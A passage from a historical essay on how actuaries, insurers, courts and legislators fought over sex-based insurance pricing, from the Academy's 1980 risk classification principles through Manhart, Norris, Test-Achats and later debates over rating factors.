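| Choice of factors | Cost-related, and no "prejudicial factors irrelevant to expected cost" | "relevant cost-related factors" |
| Must a factor cause the loss? | Desirable, not necessary | Cannot be a requirement |
| Must customers be able to control it? | Appealing, not necessary | Often desirable, a matter for judgment |

Munson was giving a speech, so some of the differences may be his phrasing rather than the committee's revisions. The change from "socially acceptable" to "acceptable to the public" is slight in any case, and matters less than the warnings the committee attached to the phrase. It wrote that public values are hard to determine, vary between groups and change over time, and that lawmakers who restrict classification must weigh public acceptability against adverse selection and market disruption. It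 attached no such warnings to expected cost. In the final text, fair prices reflect differences in expected cost, with "no intended redistribution or subsidy among the classes".

Munson knew that these two principles could conflict. He told his colleagues that a law banning sex as a factor would presumably make unisex prices socially acceptable, because elected representatives would have chosen them. Those prices would still fail the cost principle. The Statement advises striking a balance but gives no rule for deciding which principle takes priority.

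Critics of sex-based pricing most wanted two tests for rating factors, causality and controllability. Sex would fail both, because being male does not itself cause car crashes and people do not choose their sex. By making both tests optional, the committee removed two of the main grounds on which outsiders could call a predictive factor unfair. It had respectable reasons. Insurers often cannot prove that a factor causes losses. The committee wrote that living in a river valley does not cause a flood, but an insurer may sensibly charge more there. Age, like sex, is beyond people's control, and even H.R. 100, the main federal bill against sex-based pricing, let insurers use it. Strictly requiring either test would have ruled out factors that almost everyone accepts. However, the committee did not ask for stronger justification when a factor was also a protected characteristic, though it could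 have.

In November 1978, an NAIC task force on car insurance had already concluded that a statistical correlation with losses was not enough to justify a rating factor. It recommended that regulators also consider causality, reliability, social acceptability and incentive value. Applying those criteria, it called for banning sex and marital status as rating factors.

A passage on measurement also favored existing practice. The committee gave age, sex, occupation and location as examples of factors that insurers could generally determine reliably. It listed "driving pattern" and moral character among those they could not yet determine so readily. The National Organization for Women (NOW) later asked car insurers to replace sex with mileage.

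Elsewhere the committee conceded that there is "no one statistically correct risk classification system", and that the choice depends on the insurer's management philosophy and the designer's judgment. A lawyer challenging sex-based rates could have quoted that sentence to support the case.

The Academy sent the Statement to every state insurance department and to reporters, and sometimes attached it to testimony in Washington. The Casualty Actuarial Society and the Society of Actuaries added it to their exam syllabuses, so people entering the profession learned it in training.

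### What the actuaries said to one another

Judging by their own meetings, the actuaries were almost certainly responding to outside pressure. Munson told the April 1980 session that abandoning sex distinctions was clearly the greatest challenge to risk classification in life insurance and annuities. In January 1979, Representative John Dingell of Michigan had introduced H.R. 100, the Nondiscrimination in Insurance Act, which would have barred insurers from using race, color, religion, sex or national origin in any kind of insurance, including policies already in force. Senator Mark Hatfield introduced a parallel bill in March 1980. A week later, Munson's committee issued a press statement defending actuaries' freedom to differentiate by sex, after the teachers' pension fund TIAA-CREF announced that it would move to unisex tables.

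Litigation seems more likely than H.R. 100 to have first prompted the Academy to write its principles, though the bill probably explains the urgency that followed. By Munson's account, the committee began about two years before November 1980, around the end of 1978 and shortly before Dingell introduced the bill. The Supreme Court had ruled against unequal pension contributions earlier that year in *Manhart*, a case in which the Academy and the Society of Actuaries had filed a joint brief.

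Some speakers in April discussed tactics openly. David Lipkin suggested that actuaries would argue more effectively if they told people which groups would lose, such as women buying life insurance. Paul Rotter said nobody could claim that unisex tables would bankrupt the industry. He wanted the Academy to argue the social question and put the technical material in an addendum, and Munson replied that the committee agreed. Munson also said, "We can live with unisex tables", though he thought any redistribution between the sexes should happen through taxes and subsidies. Daniel Case, who worked on the subject for the American Council of Life Insurance, said that marketing considerations governed insurers' classes to a considerable extent. For example, companies had been reluctant to make nonsmokers the standard class and call smokers substandard.

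The Society of Actuaries' *Risk Classification* (1980) shows how the profession defended its conclusions in public. It is the transcript of a mock hearing on an invented state bill modeled on H.R. 100. Charles Hewitt, the president of a reinsurance company, spoke for the Academy, having led the drafting of its testimony to Congress. He said actuaries' conclusions rested on facts and judgments "unadulterated" by wishes or social goals. Ann Wynia, a real Minnesota legislator who had sponsored a unisex bill, asked whether choosing which groups to study was itself a value judgment. She also asked whether actuaries had compared the mortality of religious groups, and Hewitt said he knew of no such studies.

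Wynia then turned to race. In the figures before the panel, the gap in life expectancy was 7.7 years between women and men and 5.7 years between white and Black Americans, yet insurers now used the same tables for both races. Hewitt replied that the racial gap came from diet, housing and medical care, and had nearly disappeared by age 60. That is a serious answer for pensions, but it relies on the cause of the difference, and he had earlier argued that classification need not depend on causes. When asked whether insurers had gone bankrupt or stopped serving Black customers after the bans on racial pricing, he said he knew of no case. Yet Frederick Hoffman, Prudential's statistician, had warned in 1896 that insurers would have to refuse Black applicants.

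Hewitt's best argument concerned annuities. Women live longer on average, so an insurer with one price for both sexes has to guess how many women will buy. If it guesses too low, the price will be a bargain for women, they will buy more annuities than expected, and the insurer will lose money. If it then raises the price, more men will leave. TIAA-CREF could avoid this because it knew in advance roughly how many women and men it would cover. The argument is weaker for car insurance, which most drivers have to buy.

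Hewitt conceded that correlation alone could not justify a factor and that actuaries had to respect social standards, which he said they should look to legislatures and courts to define. Yet he urged the panel of legislators he was addressing not to act. He said the Academy would accept the bill if they amended it to allow "fair" sexual discrimination supported by statistics. That amendment would have written the actuaries' definition into the law meant to override it.

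### The campaign against H.R. 100 and S. 372

At two days of hearings on H.R. 100, the unisex pricing bill, in August 1980, Representative James Scheuer asked the Academy to analyze the bill's economic impact. Munson was pleased and thought the Academy might be the only practical source for such an analysis. Its board approved the study without dissent. By then Munson's committee had publicly taken a side on the central issue. That does not make its numbers wrong, but Congress had no comparable body working for the bill's supporters.

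The fight peaked in 1983, when supporters again pushed H.R. 100, along with a Senate bill, S. 372. Horan recounts that insurance lobbyists first offered to help shape a compromise. They withdrew the offer after a majority of insurance executives vowed to fight, which angered many congressional leaders. Several companies then bought full-page newspaper advertisements. Aetna ran more than a dozen under the title "Our Case for Sex Discrimination".

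Barbara Lautzenheiser chaired a Washington group called the Committee for Fair Insurance Rates. In November 1983 *The New York Times* published a letter from her under the headline "Unisex Pricing Is Unfair to Women". She argued that women are biologically superior to men in longevity and that lifestyle could not explain the whole difference. The group's name and the headline both implied that the existing rates were fair, and the headline also implied that the bills would hurt women.

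The Academy's estimates supplied figures for that message. Under the bills, women would pay $360 million more a year for life insurance and $700 million more for car insurance, but save $69 million on health insurance and $37 million on disability insurance, a net loss of $954 million a year. The Academy also estimated that the administrative cost of compliance could reach $1.3 billion. The American Council of Life Insurance warned of bankruptcies and of an immediate $14.5 billion cost from raising women's benefits to the level of men's.

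NOW came to the opposite conclusion. It estimated that a woman who bought car, health, disability and life insurance and an annuity would pay $16,000 more over her lifetime than an otherwise identical man. It also calculated that women would save $1 billion a year on car insurance once insurers stopped overcharging them.

Part of the disagreement came from comparing different things. NOW included annuities, on which women did badly, while the four Academy figures that Horan reports leave them out. On car insurance, NOW assumed that companies would replace sex with mileage, which would lower women's premiums at every age because women drove less on average. If insurers instead merged young women with young men and changed nothing else, young women would lose their discount, and one would expect a large increase like the Academy's. The bills required insurers to stop using sex as a factor but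 let them choose what replaced it. Neither side's total showed voters how much of it depended on that choice.

The $14.5 billion figure also depended on how the bill was drafted. Much of the difficulty came from policies already in force, and Munson had noted in 1980 that Congress might limit the bill to new business. His committee planned a separate estimate for each version.

Existing prices also did not follow mortality as closely as the slogan of fair rates implied. Marcia Greenberger of the National Women's Law Center compared the ten largest insurers and found that a 45-year-old woman paid between 8 and 67 percent less than a man for a standard life policy, although the companies were all pricing the same difference in longevity. Wynia saw a similar inconsistency in Minnesota, where the industry cited a longevity gap of seven or eight years when it opposed her unisex bill, then supported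 a bill that capped the difference in rates at five years.

Senator Bob Packwood, a Republican who backed the legislation, said he was "absolutely infuriated" by publicity he considered inaccurate. One activist accused the lobby of sending Congress "personal" letters that the industry had composed. In June 1983 *Time* gave the bills a better than even chance of passing, but Horan writes that they were dead by the end of the year.

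### Why insurers fought and why they won

According to Horan, insurers met a moral accusation by presenting their work as impartial calculation. C. Robert Hall of the National Association of Independent Insurers testified in 1978 that the industry "refrains from moral pronouncements" and measures risk as accurately as it can. Ochigame writes that the industry spread the concept of actuarial fairness to protect itself. Bunker (2014), in *Industry Warriors*, likewise concludes that insurers succeeded in framing underwriting as an economic matter best left to companies and markets. These accounts are not fully independent, because Ochigame relies on Horan's research for this episode and Bunker borrows the idea of an "actuarial way of thinking" from that research.

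Hewitt's performance at the mock hearing supports this explanation. The advertising campaign supports it less well, because its main message, about who would pay more, was an ordinary political argument. Rotter and Munson had wanted to make the social case openly. The industry seems to have used both technical and political arguments. Its technical authority protected the premise that expected cost defines a fair price, which let insurers describe any departure from current rates as a subsidy that women would be forced to pay.

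Horan also thinks the activists weakened their own case. By complaining that insurers' data were old and asking for better classifications, they accepted the idea that accurate prediction makes a price fair. This criticism is somewhat harsh, because pricing by mileage instead of sex would have changed what millions of drivers paid, and a campaign to abolish risk classification would surely have won fewer votes.

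The documents support only limited conclusions about motive. Horan finds that many insurers were defending "principle as much as profit", and Krippner, who read their court filings, takes the stated arguments largely at face value while acknowledging that insurers wrote them for the public. The actuaries' sessions are better evidence because the speakers were addressing colleagues, and several clearly believed that cross-subsidies were unfair. But sex was also cheap to record, and changing every policy would have been expensive, so the transcripts cannot show how much of the speakers' position came from belief and how much from financial interest.

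The National Organization for Women (NOW) thought it had found a case where insurers applied the cost principle unevenly. Women outlived men by about six years, and pension and annuity prices reflected all six. NOW said life insurers gave women credit for only three. If so, companies applied the principle in full when it raised women's prices and by half when it lowered them. However, NOW was a party to the dispute, and people who buy life insurance may not live as long as the population at large. The smaller policies that women bought also cost more to administer per dollar of cover. The comparison suggests bad faith but does not prove it.

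Krippner looks for the answer in the tools of pricing rather than in anyone's intentions. Insurance descends from mutual aid societies whose members paid equal shares into a common fund, which worked best when members faced similar risks. In 1697 Daniel Defoe advised organizers to "sort the World into Parcels", with sailors in one society and soldiers in another. Modern insurers keep such groups within a single company and call them risk classes. Because the fund has to cover a given total, a lower price for one class means a higher price for another, so insurers see any merging of classes as making one class subsidize another.

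Sex suits this system unusually well because actuaries wanted about 10,000 people in each class, and sex splits the population into two large halves. Companies also had decades of records sorted by sex. Krippner uses a long lawsuit against the insurer Equitable in Maryland to show how the habit sustained itself. Equitable said it would stop using sex if new data on cholesterol, driving records and other factors made the difference between men and women insignificant. But it sorted customers by age, sex and smoking before adjusting for the other factors. NOW's lawyers objected that data organized by sex could not show how well rates would work without it.

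This explains why insurers kept using sex better than it explains why they adopted it. Mutual societies are centuries old, but sex entered life insurance prices in the 1950s, for marketing reasons that Krippner describes well. The arithmetic also fits race badly. Krippner notes that only about 13 percent of Americans were nonwhite in the 1970s, which made race a less convenient way to divide customers, yet insurers had used it for some seventy years. State bans and changing opinion must have helped end the practice. The tools also made sex convenient but not indispensable, since TIAA-CREF could plan for unisex tables and Munson could accept them.

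A member of Congress might also have voted no for reasons unrelated to either account. Opponents of the bills said that many women would pay more for car and life insurance. This was probably true for women who bought little else, at least until insurers found another rating factor to replace sex. Horan adds that the Equal Rights Amendment had failed less than a year earlier, and that many activists may not have wanted another fight. Some supporters openly accepted that women might pay more. "We may have to pay a price for equality," said Johanna Mendelson of the American Association of University Women, who expected the costs to even out eventually. Insurers could tell a young woman how much more her next car premium would be, but she would wait forty years to gain from an annuity.

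## Unisex rulings and laws, and what they did to prices

Congress never passed the unisex insurance bills, but courts, state legislatures and regulators restricted sex-based prices anyway. Insurers and pension funds usually defended those prices by arguing that they matched expected costs. Judges seldom disputed the arithmetic, but they asked whether the law allowed cost as a justification.

### Manhart and accurate averages

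The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund, without an insurance company. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received equal monthly pensions, but women lived a few years longer on average and so collected more payments. The department therefore made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84 percent more than its 10,000 male employees, so a woman took home less than a man with the same salary.

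Female employees sued in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay because of sex. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that women outlive men on average but held that requiring women to make larger pension contributions was illegal. Many women die younger than the average man, and they would have received smaller paychecks throughout their careers and got nothing in return. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to treat such a woman worse.

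The department replied that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidize women's pensions. Stevens answered that group insurance involves many subsidies, such as unmarried workers helping to pay for married workers' pensions, and that "nothing more than habit" makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. He added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race, but nobody could read Title VII as permitting lower pay for one race on that basis. The department had not followed its own principle consistently either, since it charged men and women equally for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer.

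The department also argued that it had charged for longevity, not sex. But its formula ignored all other influences on longevity, such as smoking. Stevens quoted the appeals court judge who had written, "Sex is exactly what it is based on."

Chief Justice Warren Burger's dissent makes the best objection to this reasoning. He thought that because an employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for a job but nobody can test when she will die, using reliable group statistics was as close to individual treatment as a pension plan could get. The majority later answered that employers cannot test for every job skill in advance either, and Title VII still forbids them to use race or sex as a substitute. That is a sound reading of the statute. A pension fund can still predict its costs by counting the women and men it covers, which the Court expressly allowed, and then charge everyone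 the same rate.

The Society of Actuaries and the American Academy of Actuaries filed a joint brief in this case. The Court listed it separately from the briefs urging reversal or affirmance, and Stevens did not cite it. Some outside groups warned that men would leave the plan for better terms elsewhere. But the department had charged men and women equal contributions since 1975 and could not point to any such departures. Stevens thought the reason was obvious, since a man could not leave the plan without leaving his job.

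The Court limited its ruling in two ways. It refused to order refunds, because pension administrators could reasonably have believed that their plans were lawful and because sudden liabilities might fall on other workers and retirees. It also said that an employer could set aside equal sums for everyone and let each retiree buy the largest pension available "in the open market", where insurers still priced by sex.

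### Norris and the monthly check

Arizona's plan for state employees came close to that exception. Employees could put part of their salary into a retirement account, postpone the tax on it, and later convert the balance into a lifetime annuity. Men and women could contribute the same amounts. But the state had chosen the insurance companies, and all of them used separate mortality tables for women and men.

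Nathalie Norris, who worked for Arizona's Department of Economic Security, was contributing $199.50 a month to her account. According to the facts agreed by both sides in *Norris v. Arizona Governing Committee* (US District Court, D. Arizona, 1980), the account would hold $53,890.93 when she turned 65 and pay her $320.11 a month for life. A man with the same balance would receive $354.07 a month, whether or not he smoked.

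Arizona argued that the two annuities were worth the same, because a woman would probably collect her smaller checks for longer. In the US Supreme Court's *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five justices rejected this defense. The two annuities have equal value only if one predicts each person's lifespan from their sex, and *Manhart* had already forbidden employers to do that. Arizona also could not blame the insurers, because it had invited their bids, asked them to quote separate rates for men and women, and barred employees from buying annuities elsewhere under the plan.

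The justices also split five to four on the remedy, and Sandra Day O'Connor was the only one in both majorities. Annuities are paid from contributions that employees made years earlier, so paying women the male rate on old contributions would have required money that Arizona's plan had never collected. Justice Lewis Powell cited a Labor Department estimate that such a rule would cost employers nationwide between $817 million and $1.26 billion a year. O'Connor feared that it could bankrupt pension funds. The Court therefore required equal benefits only on contributions made after its judgment took effect on August 1, 1983. Strum (1985) told actuaries in *Sex After Norris* that further rulings had already made this cutoff less clear.

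Even for new contributions, employers could equalize benefits without paying everyone the male rate. O'Connor said they could use a table reflecting the average longevity of all their workers. If equal numbers of women and men bought annuities with accounts like Norris's, everyone would receive about $336 a month under a blended table, which is $16 more for women and $18 less for men.

Insurers predicted that employers would stop offering annuities, and Arizona had already done so after losing in the appeals court. Its employees could still buy annuities privately, but only after withdrawing their savings and paying tax on them. Elsewhere the adjustment seems to have been easier. Yohalem's *The Norris Decision* reports a survey in which 37 state employee plans already treated the sexes equally and 13 did not. The teachers' fund TIAA-CREF announced five days after the ruling that it would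 adopt merged tables.

Both decisions apply only to employment because Title VII regulates employers. The majority in *Norris* wrote that its judgment would "in no way preclude any insurance company" from selling annuities priced by sex. O'Connor compared a woman who bought one privately to a woman who earns the same wages as men in a town where shops charge women more, and who may have a grievance, but not against her employer. After 1983, an insurer could therefore sell sex-based annuities to the public even if it could not supply them to an employer's plan.

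### Pennsylvania, Montana and California

Restrictions on private insurance had to come from other laws. Pennsylvania's car insurance statute contained the standard ban on "unfairly discriminatory" rates. A young man complained that the insurer Hartford charged him more than a comparable woman, and the state insurance commissioner disapproved the rates. Hartford argued that "unfairly discriminatory" was an actuarial term, so a price difference that matched costs could not be unfair.

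In 1984 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court sided with the commissioner. It held that the commissioner could interpret the rate statute in light of the state constitution's Equal Rights Amendment, which forbids denying equal rights "because of the sex of the individual". Two years later the legislature changed the statute to allow sex-based car insurance rates supported by sound actuarial principles, but a state appeals court struck down the change in 1988 under the same amendment.

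The ruling helped young men most, and the man who complained was one of them. Insurers could comply by merging young men and young women into one class, which lowered the men's premiums and raised the women's. NOW wanted insurers to charge by the mile instead, and argued for this in *Pennsylvania NOW v. State Farm*, a complaint to the state insurance department.

NOW's case began with the unit of exposure, the amount of risk that one premium covers. Car insurers sold cover by the car-year, although cars rarely cause crashes while parked, and in the early 1980s American men drove roughly twice as far as women. A flat annual price therefore overcharged people who drove little, most of whom were women. Young women's discounts only partly corrected this, because they ended at about 25 while the difference in mileage lasted for life. NOW therefore argued that removing sex from pricing without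 adding mileage made the overcharge worse. In the earlier example of 2,000 drivers, dropping sex alone raises women's price from $400 to $550, while replacing it with mileage keeps their average at $400.

Insurers objected that customers could understate their mileage and that some miles are riskier than others, since a collision is more likely in city traffic than on an empty highway. NOW proposed having someone read the odometer to prevent false reports. It had no equally simple answer to the second objection, although a price per mile can vary by place and driving record, just as a price per year does. The complaint failed, and insurers continued to charge by the year.

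Montana's legislature went further than any other state's. A law passed in 1983 barred insurers from using sex or marital status in any type of insurance, including life insurance and annuities, from October 1985. The legislature let insurers use both factors again in 2021. It could do this with an ordinary bill, whereas the state constitution had blocked Pennsylvania's legislature.

California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, barred car insurers from using sex to set premiums, effective January 1, 2019. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must give the most weight to a customer's driving record, annual mileage and years of experience, in that order. Any other factor needs the commissioner's permission and a substantial relationship to the risk of loss, and sex had been one of these optional factors. *What Women Pay More Than Men for Auto Insurance* (Pew Charitable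 Trusts, 2019) cites several studies which found that women over 25 often paid more than otherwise identical men, especially between 40 and 60. By 2019, a ban could plausibly help many female drivers in California, where the formula already included mileage, although opponents of the federal bills had warned that unisex pricing would cost women more.

### Test-Achats and the exemption for accurate data

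The European Union had tried a compromise in a 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services. The directive required insurers to stop letting sex affect individual premiums and benefits in contracts made after December 21, 2007. But Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk, "based on relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data". According to Thompsons' *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and ors v Conseil des Ministres*, the data also had to be publicly available, and states using the exemption had to review it by December 21, 2012.

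This exemption put a version of the actuarial definition into European law, with a stronger duty to publish evidence than most American insurers faced. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. Two individuals and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether the exemption was valid.

In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption from a directive's unisex premium rule without examining any mortality tables. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had questioned whether women and men are in comparable situations when their risks differ. The Court replied that the directive itself treated them as comparable, since its purpose was to introduce unisex premiums.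 Because the exemption had no end date, states could use it to postpone unisex premiums forever, so it conflicted with Articles 21 and 23 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibit sex discrimination and require equality between women and men.

This reasoning is narrower than *Manhart*'s. The EU's lawmakers had committed themselves to unisex pricing, and the Court held them to it. The Court did not say that accurate averages can never justify unequal prices, and a temporary exemption might have survived. The Court gave insurers until December 21, 2012, the date already set for the review, which left them almost 22 months to change their prices.

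The ruling affected only new contracts. It covered private insurance but not workplace pensions, which a separate directive governs, so it had nearly the opposite scope to the American decisions. It banned only the use of sex itself, and the European Commission's guidelines allowed insurers to keep using factors correlated with sex if they were "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission gave no statistical test for deciding when a factor qualifies, which left insurers to interpret the phrase.

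### Forecasts of the European ban

Most of the best-known figures on the European ban are predictions. ABI (2010), the trade group for British insurers, warned that a ban could have significant costs, which consumers would pay. It expected young women and older men to pay more for car insurance, and young men and older women to pay less. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) estimated that unisex prices would settle above the average of the old male and female prices. Insurers would have to pay for new price lists and computer systems, and they might add a margin because they were uncertain how many women and men would buy.

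The most detailed study of car insurance, *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, working paper 2014, journal version 2016), is also a forecast, despite its title. It uses one German insurer's prices from 2011, the year before the ban, for about 36,000 liability policies that covered a single driver. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men paid €129 a year more than women with the same car, mileage and other characteristics. The gap nearly vanished in middle age and then reversed, with women aged 71 to 75 paying about €37 more than comparable men.

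Aseervatham and colleagues then compared two ways of removing sex from pricing. In the first, the insurer deletes sex from the model and recalculates the effects of everything else. In the second, which the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011, the insurer keeps sex in the model to separate its effect from the others, then applies the average of the male and female effects to everyone's price.

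A small example shows why the methods differ. Suppose a powerful car adds €200 to expected costs and being male adds €100, so the four prices are:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Small car | €300 | €400 |
| Powerful car | €500 | €600 |

Half of all drivers have powerful cars. Men make up 80 percent of those drivers and 40 percent of drivers of small cars. If the insurer simply drops sex from its pricing, it charges the average cost of each type of car, which is €340 for small cars and €580 for powerful ones. The difference grows from €200 to €240 because engine power now acts partly as a proxy for sex. Pope and Sydnor's method removes this proxy effect, so the prices are €360 and €560 and the difference stays at €200. Both methods raise the same revenue, but most women pay a little less and most men a little more when the insurer simply drops sex.

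In the German data, the two methods gave almost identical prices for middle-aged drivers but different prices for young and old drivers, with the largest differences for young women. Women aged 21 to 25 drove cars averaging 59 kilowatts, against 78 for men of that age, so engine power could still act as a partial proxy for sex in a model that omitted it. Deleting sex reduced the share of price variation that the model explained only from 83.9 to 83.6 percent, and adding combinations of age and other characteristics would recover some of that loss.

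The proxy effect was modest here because most available factors were only weakly related to sex. In a computer simulation, Aseervatham and colleagues found that a factor with a correlation of 0.6 with sex, about twice the highest in their data, preserved roughly 30 percent of the original price gap. Modern insurers with more data could preserve more of it. The prices date from 2011, before the ban, so they cannot show whether insurers looked for substitutes afterward.

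The study also assumed that the insurer's existing prices reflected risk. When it tried to predict accidents instead of prices, very few characteristics had a significant effect, and it concluded that it probably had too little claims data. The old prices may still have been right, but the €129 gap is evidence of what the insurer charged, and only indirect evidence of what young men cost to insure.

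Pope and Sydnor's method requires insurers to collect customers' sex in order to remove its influence. A regulator checking for proxy effects would need the same information.

### What happened after the bans

German health insurance provides better evidence of how customers responded to a ban. Some Germans can choose between public insurance, whose contributions depend on income, and private insurance, which charged women more before the European ban. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* used a national household survey to compare how often women and men switched before and after the ban. Women became more likely, relative to men, to move from public to private insurance. Since women have higher medical costs on average, this made the private pool more expensive to insure and the public pool less expensive.

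Insurers had warned about this kind of selection, but it did not amount to a market failure. The study found no significant change in how often women left private insurance relative to men, probably because German rules make it hard to return to the public system. It also found no significant effect on premiums, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

Insurers can also respond by changing the product. *Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation* models a ban on sex-based annuity prices, which should move money from men to women because women live longer. If insurers can offer several contracts instead of one, the amount transferred may fall by half. An insurer might, for example, offer one annuity with larger payments in the early years, which appeals to people who expect to die sooner, and another that pays more later. Men and women would then tend to choose different contracts,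 and a regulator who checked only whether prices depended on sex would find no violation.

Aseervatham and colleagues cite two studies from the 1980s that reported higher car premiums after unisex rules in Michigan and Montana. One came from the All-Industry Research Advisory Council, which insurers funded. A rise after a ban could have other causes, and premiums can rise for young women without rising on average, so a before-and-after comparison is not enough to support these results. Montana's insurance market did keep working for decades under its rule.

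There is more evidence for the warnings about who would pay more than for the warnings of collapse. Women who had a discount could expect to lose some of it, and in Germany the mix of customers shifted. Arizona's withdrawal of annuities hurt its employees. None of this resembles the bankruptcies that the life insurers' trade group predicted in 1983, though Congress never tested that prediction.

### Why the same argument won and lost

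The department in *Manhart* had tried to justify charging women more by proving that their pensions cost more. Stevens wrote that this might have worked if Title VII contained a "cost-justification defense", as the federal law on price discrimination between business customers does. That defense lets a seller escape liability by proving that one buyer costs more to serve than another.

Congress had considered a similar question about wages in 1963, when Representative Paul Findley proposed letting employers pay women less if employing them cost more, for instance because of higher turnover. Supporters of the Equal Pay Act replied that an employer worried about absenteeism or hours could measure those directly, and the House rejected the amendment. NOW later made the same argument about car insurers, who could measure mileage.

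State insurance law defined unfair discrimination by cost. Powell noted in his *Norris* dissent that most states had decided that actuarially sound sex-based tables were compatible with their bans on unfair discrimination within a class. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal statute, also bars courts from reading general federal laws as overriding state insurance regulation. The NAIC, the state regulators' association, filed a brief in *Norris* supporting Arizona and the life insurers. In most states, a woman who bought her own policy therefore had to challenge a definition that was in the statute and that both the regulator and the industry accepted.

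Wording about cost did not always save sex-based prices, however. Pennsylvania's rate statute used the insurers' language, and the EU's exemption required actuarial proof, but both gave way to a higher law that protected equality between the sexes, a constitution in Pennsylvania and a charter in the EU. Insurers could therefore meet every condition about data and still lose. Where no higher law intervened, as in Arizona's private annuity market, the insurers' definition survived even after the Supreme Court had twice refused to accept it from an employer.

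## How professional definitions entered insurance law, from rate standards to algorithms

In 1983, a Florida appeals court stopped the state's insurance commissioner from banning sex, marital status and scholastic achievement as rating factors. The commissioner had argued that a factor is unfair unless it helps cause losses. The court instead read the statute according to the actuaries' definition, holding that the fairest factors are "those that are the most actuarially sound". It pointed out that the commissioner's own department had historically judged factors by how accurately they predicted losses. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, by contrast, let its insurance commissioner reject sex-based car rates a year later.

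### From a vague statute to a court ruling

The statutes date from the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, in which Congress gave the states three years to regulate insurance before federal antitrust law would apply to whatever they left unregulated. By 1950 every state had passed a rate law. Nat Shapo, a lawyer and former Illinois insurance director, explains in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020) that most states copied the Commissioners-All Industry model bills, which banned "unfairly discriminatory" rates. Many rate laws require prices to reflect expected costs "equitably", but do not specify how an insurer should form its classes, or whether a factor must cause losses or only predict them.

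Actuaries answered those questions, first in the Academy's 1980 Statement and later in Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12 on risk classification. Under that standard, rates are "equitable" if differences in price reflect material differences in expected cost. An actuary can demonstrate that a factor is linked to expected cost by showing that it correlates with losses, and does not need to establish cause and effect. Because the statutes use the word "equitably", an actuary who has followed the standard can tell a regulator that the rates meet the legal test.

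Regulators mostly accepted this. Under the NAIC's handbook for officials who review rates, for example, charging a man and a woman different prices is unfair only if expected costs cannot reasonably explain the difference. Shapo reports that the NAIC voted down the broader criteria its task force had recommended in 1978, and that in the 2000s it rejected causality and disparate-impact standards for credit scores.

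The last step is a court ruling, such as the 1997 decision in which Maryland's highest court defined unfair discrimination as treating customers in the same class differently "based upon something other than actuarial risk". After such a ruling, a regulator who wants a different definition has to persuade the court to change its mind or the legislature to change the law. Florida's commissioner found that even the department's past reliance on the industry's measure counted against a new one.

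On Shapo's account, Congress chose cost-based pricing and the actuaries only carried it out. This is a serious objection to the idea that actuaries made the law. The 1945 Act said that the Robinson-Patman Act, a federal law on price discrimination, would apply to insurance if the states failed to act. State officials took this as an instruction to adopt that law's principle that a seller whose costs are the same may not charge two buyers different prices. But a rule about selling the same goods to two buyers leaves open how to sort customers into classes and whether correlation is enough, which was the deciding issue in the Florida case. The actuaries supplied the answers to those questions.

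The steps also did not always happen in order. The Florida ruling came before the profession's best-known ratemaking principle, which dates from 1988. Courts, regulators and actuaries probably reinforced one another over decades. Shapo, who has worked for clients on these issues, also chose the cases to support an argument, so the cases are not evidence of how often judges reasoned this way.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of legal endogeneity to explain a similar process in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but told employers little about how to comply. Employers responded with written policies and internal grievance procedures. In a 1999 article, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger showed that personnel professionals promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given that claim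 much support. The courts later came to agree, and in 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defeat some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure.

Edelman and four colleagues tested the theory in 2011 on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of such procedures. They deferred most when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something a judge could not observe, such as an employer's motive.

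Insurance fits the theory only in part. Judges cannot tell whether a rate is sound, so they too have reason to rely on what professionals consider good practice. But unlike a grievance procedure, which an employer can adopt without changing anything, a cost-based definition of fairness affects what customers pay and can stop insurers from charging what they would like.

### The principle that actuaries tried to withdraw

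In 1988, the Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS), the professional body for actuaries in car, home and business insurance, adopted a five-page statement on ratemaking. The first of its four principles defines a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs. Under the fourth, a rate passes the statutes' tests, including the ban on unfair discrimination, if it is "an actuarially sound estimate" of all the future costs the insurer can expect from covering an individual risk.

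Insurers could cite the last principle to defend any price that matched expected cost, and consumer advocates saw that they could use the same document against prices that did not. Their main target was price optimization, in which an insurer sets prices partly by how customers shop. Suppose two drivers each cost $500 a year to insure, but one compares prices at every renewal and the other never does. An insurer could charge $520 to the first and $600 to the second, although nothing about their driving explains the difference. Critics argue that this hurts poor people and people of color, who may shop around less because they have fewer options.

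In December 2020 the CAS board voted, without asking its members, to withdraw the statement and two others, one on reserves and one on valuing insurers. Insurance Journal reported the objections that followed. A task force of state regulators' actuaries wrote to the board that a "generation of actuaries" had relied on the principles. The task force called the withdrawal especially troubling at a time when insurers' rating factors were being publicly challenged as too weakly related to risk. J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America feared that the withdrawal would open a back door to price optimization.

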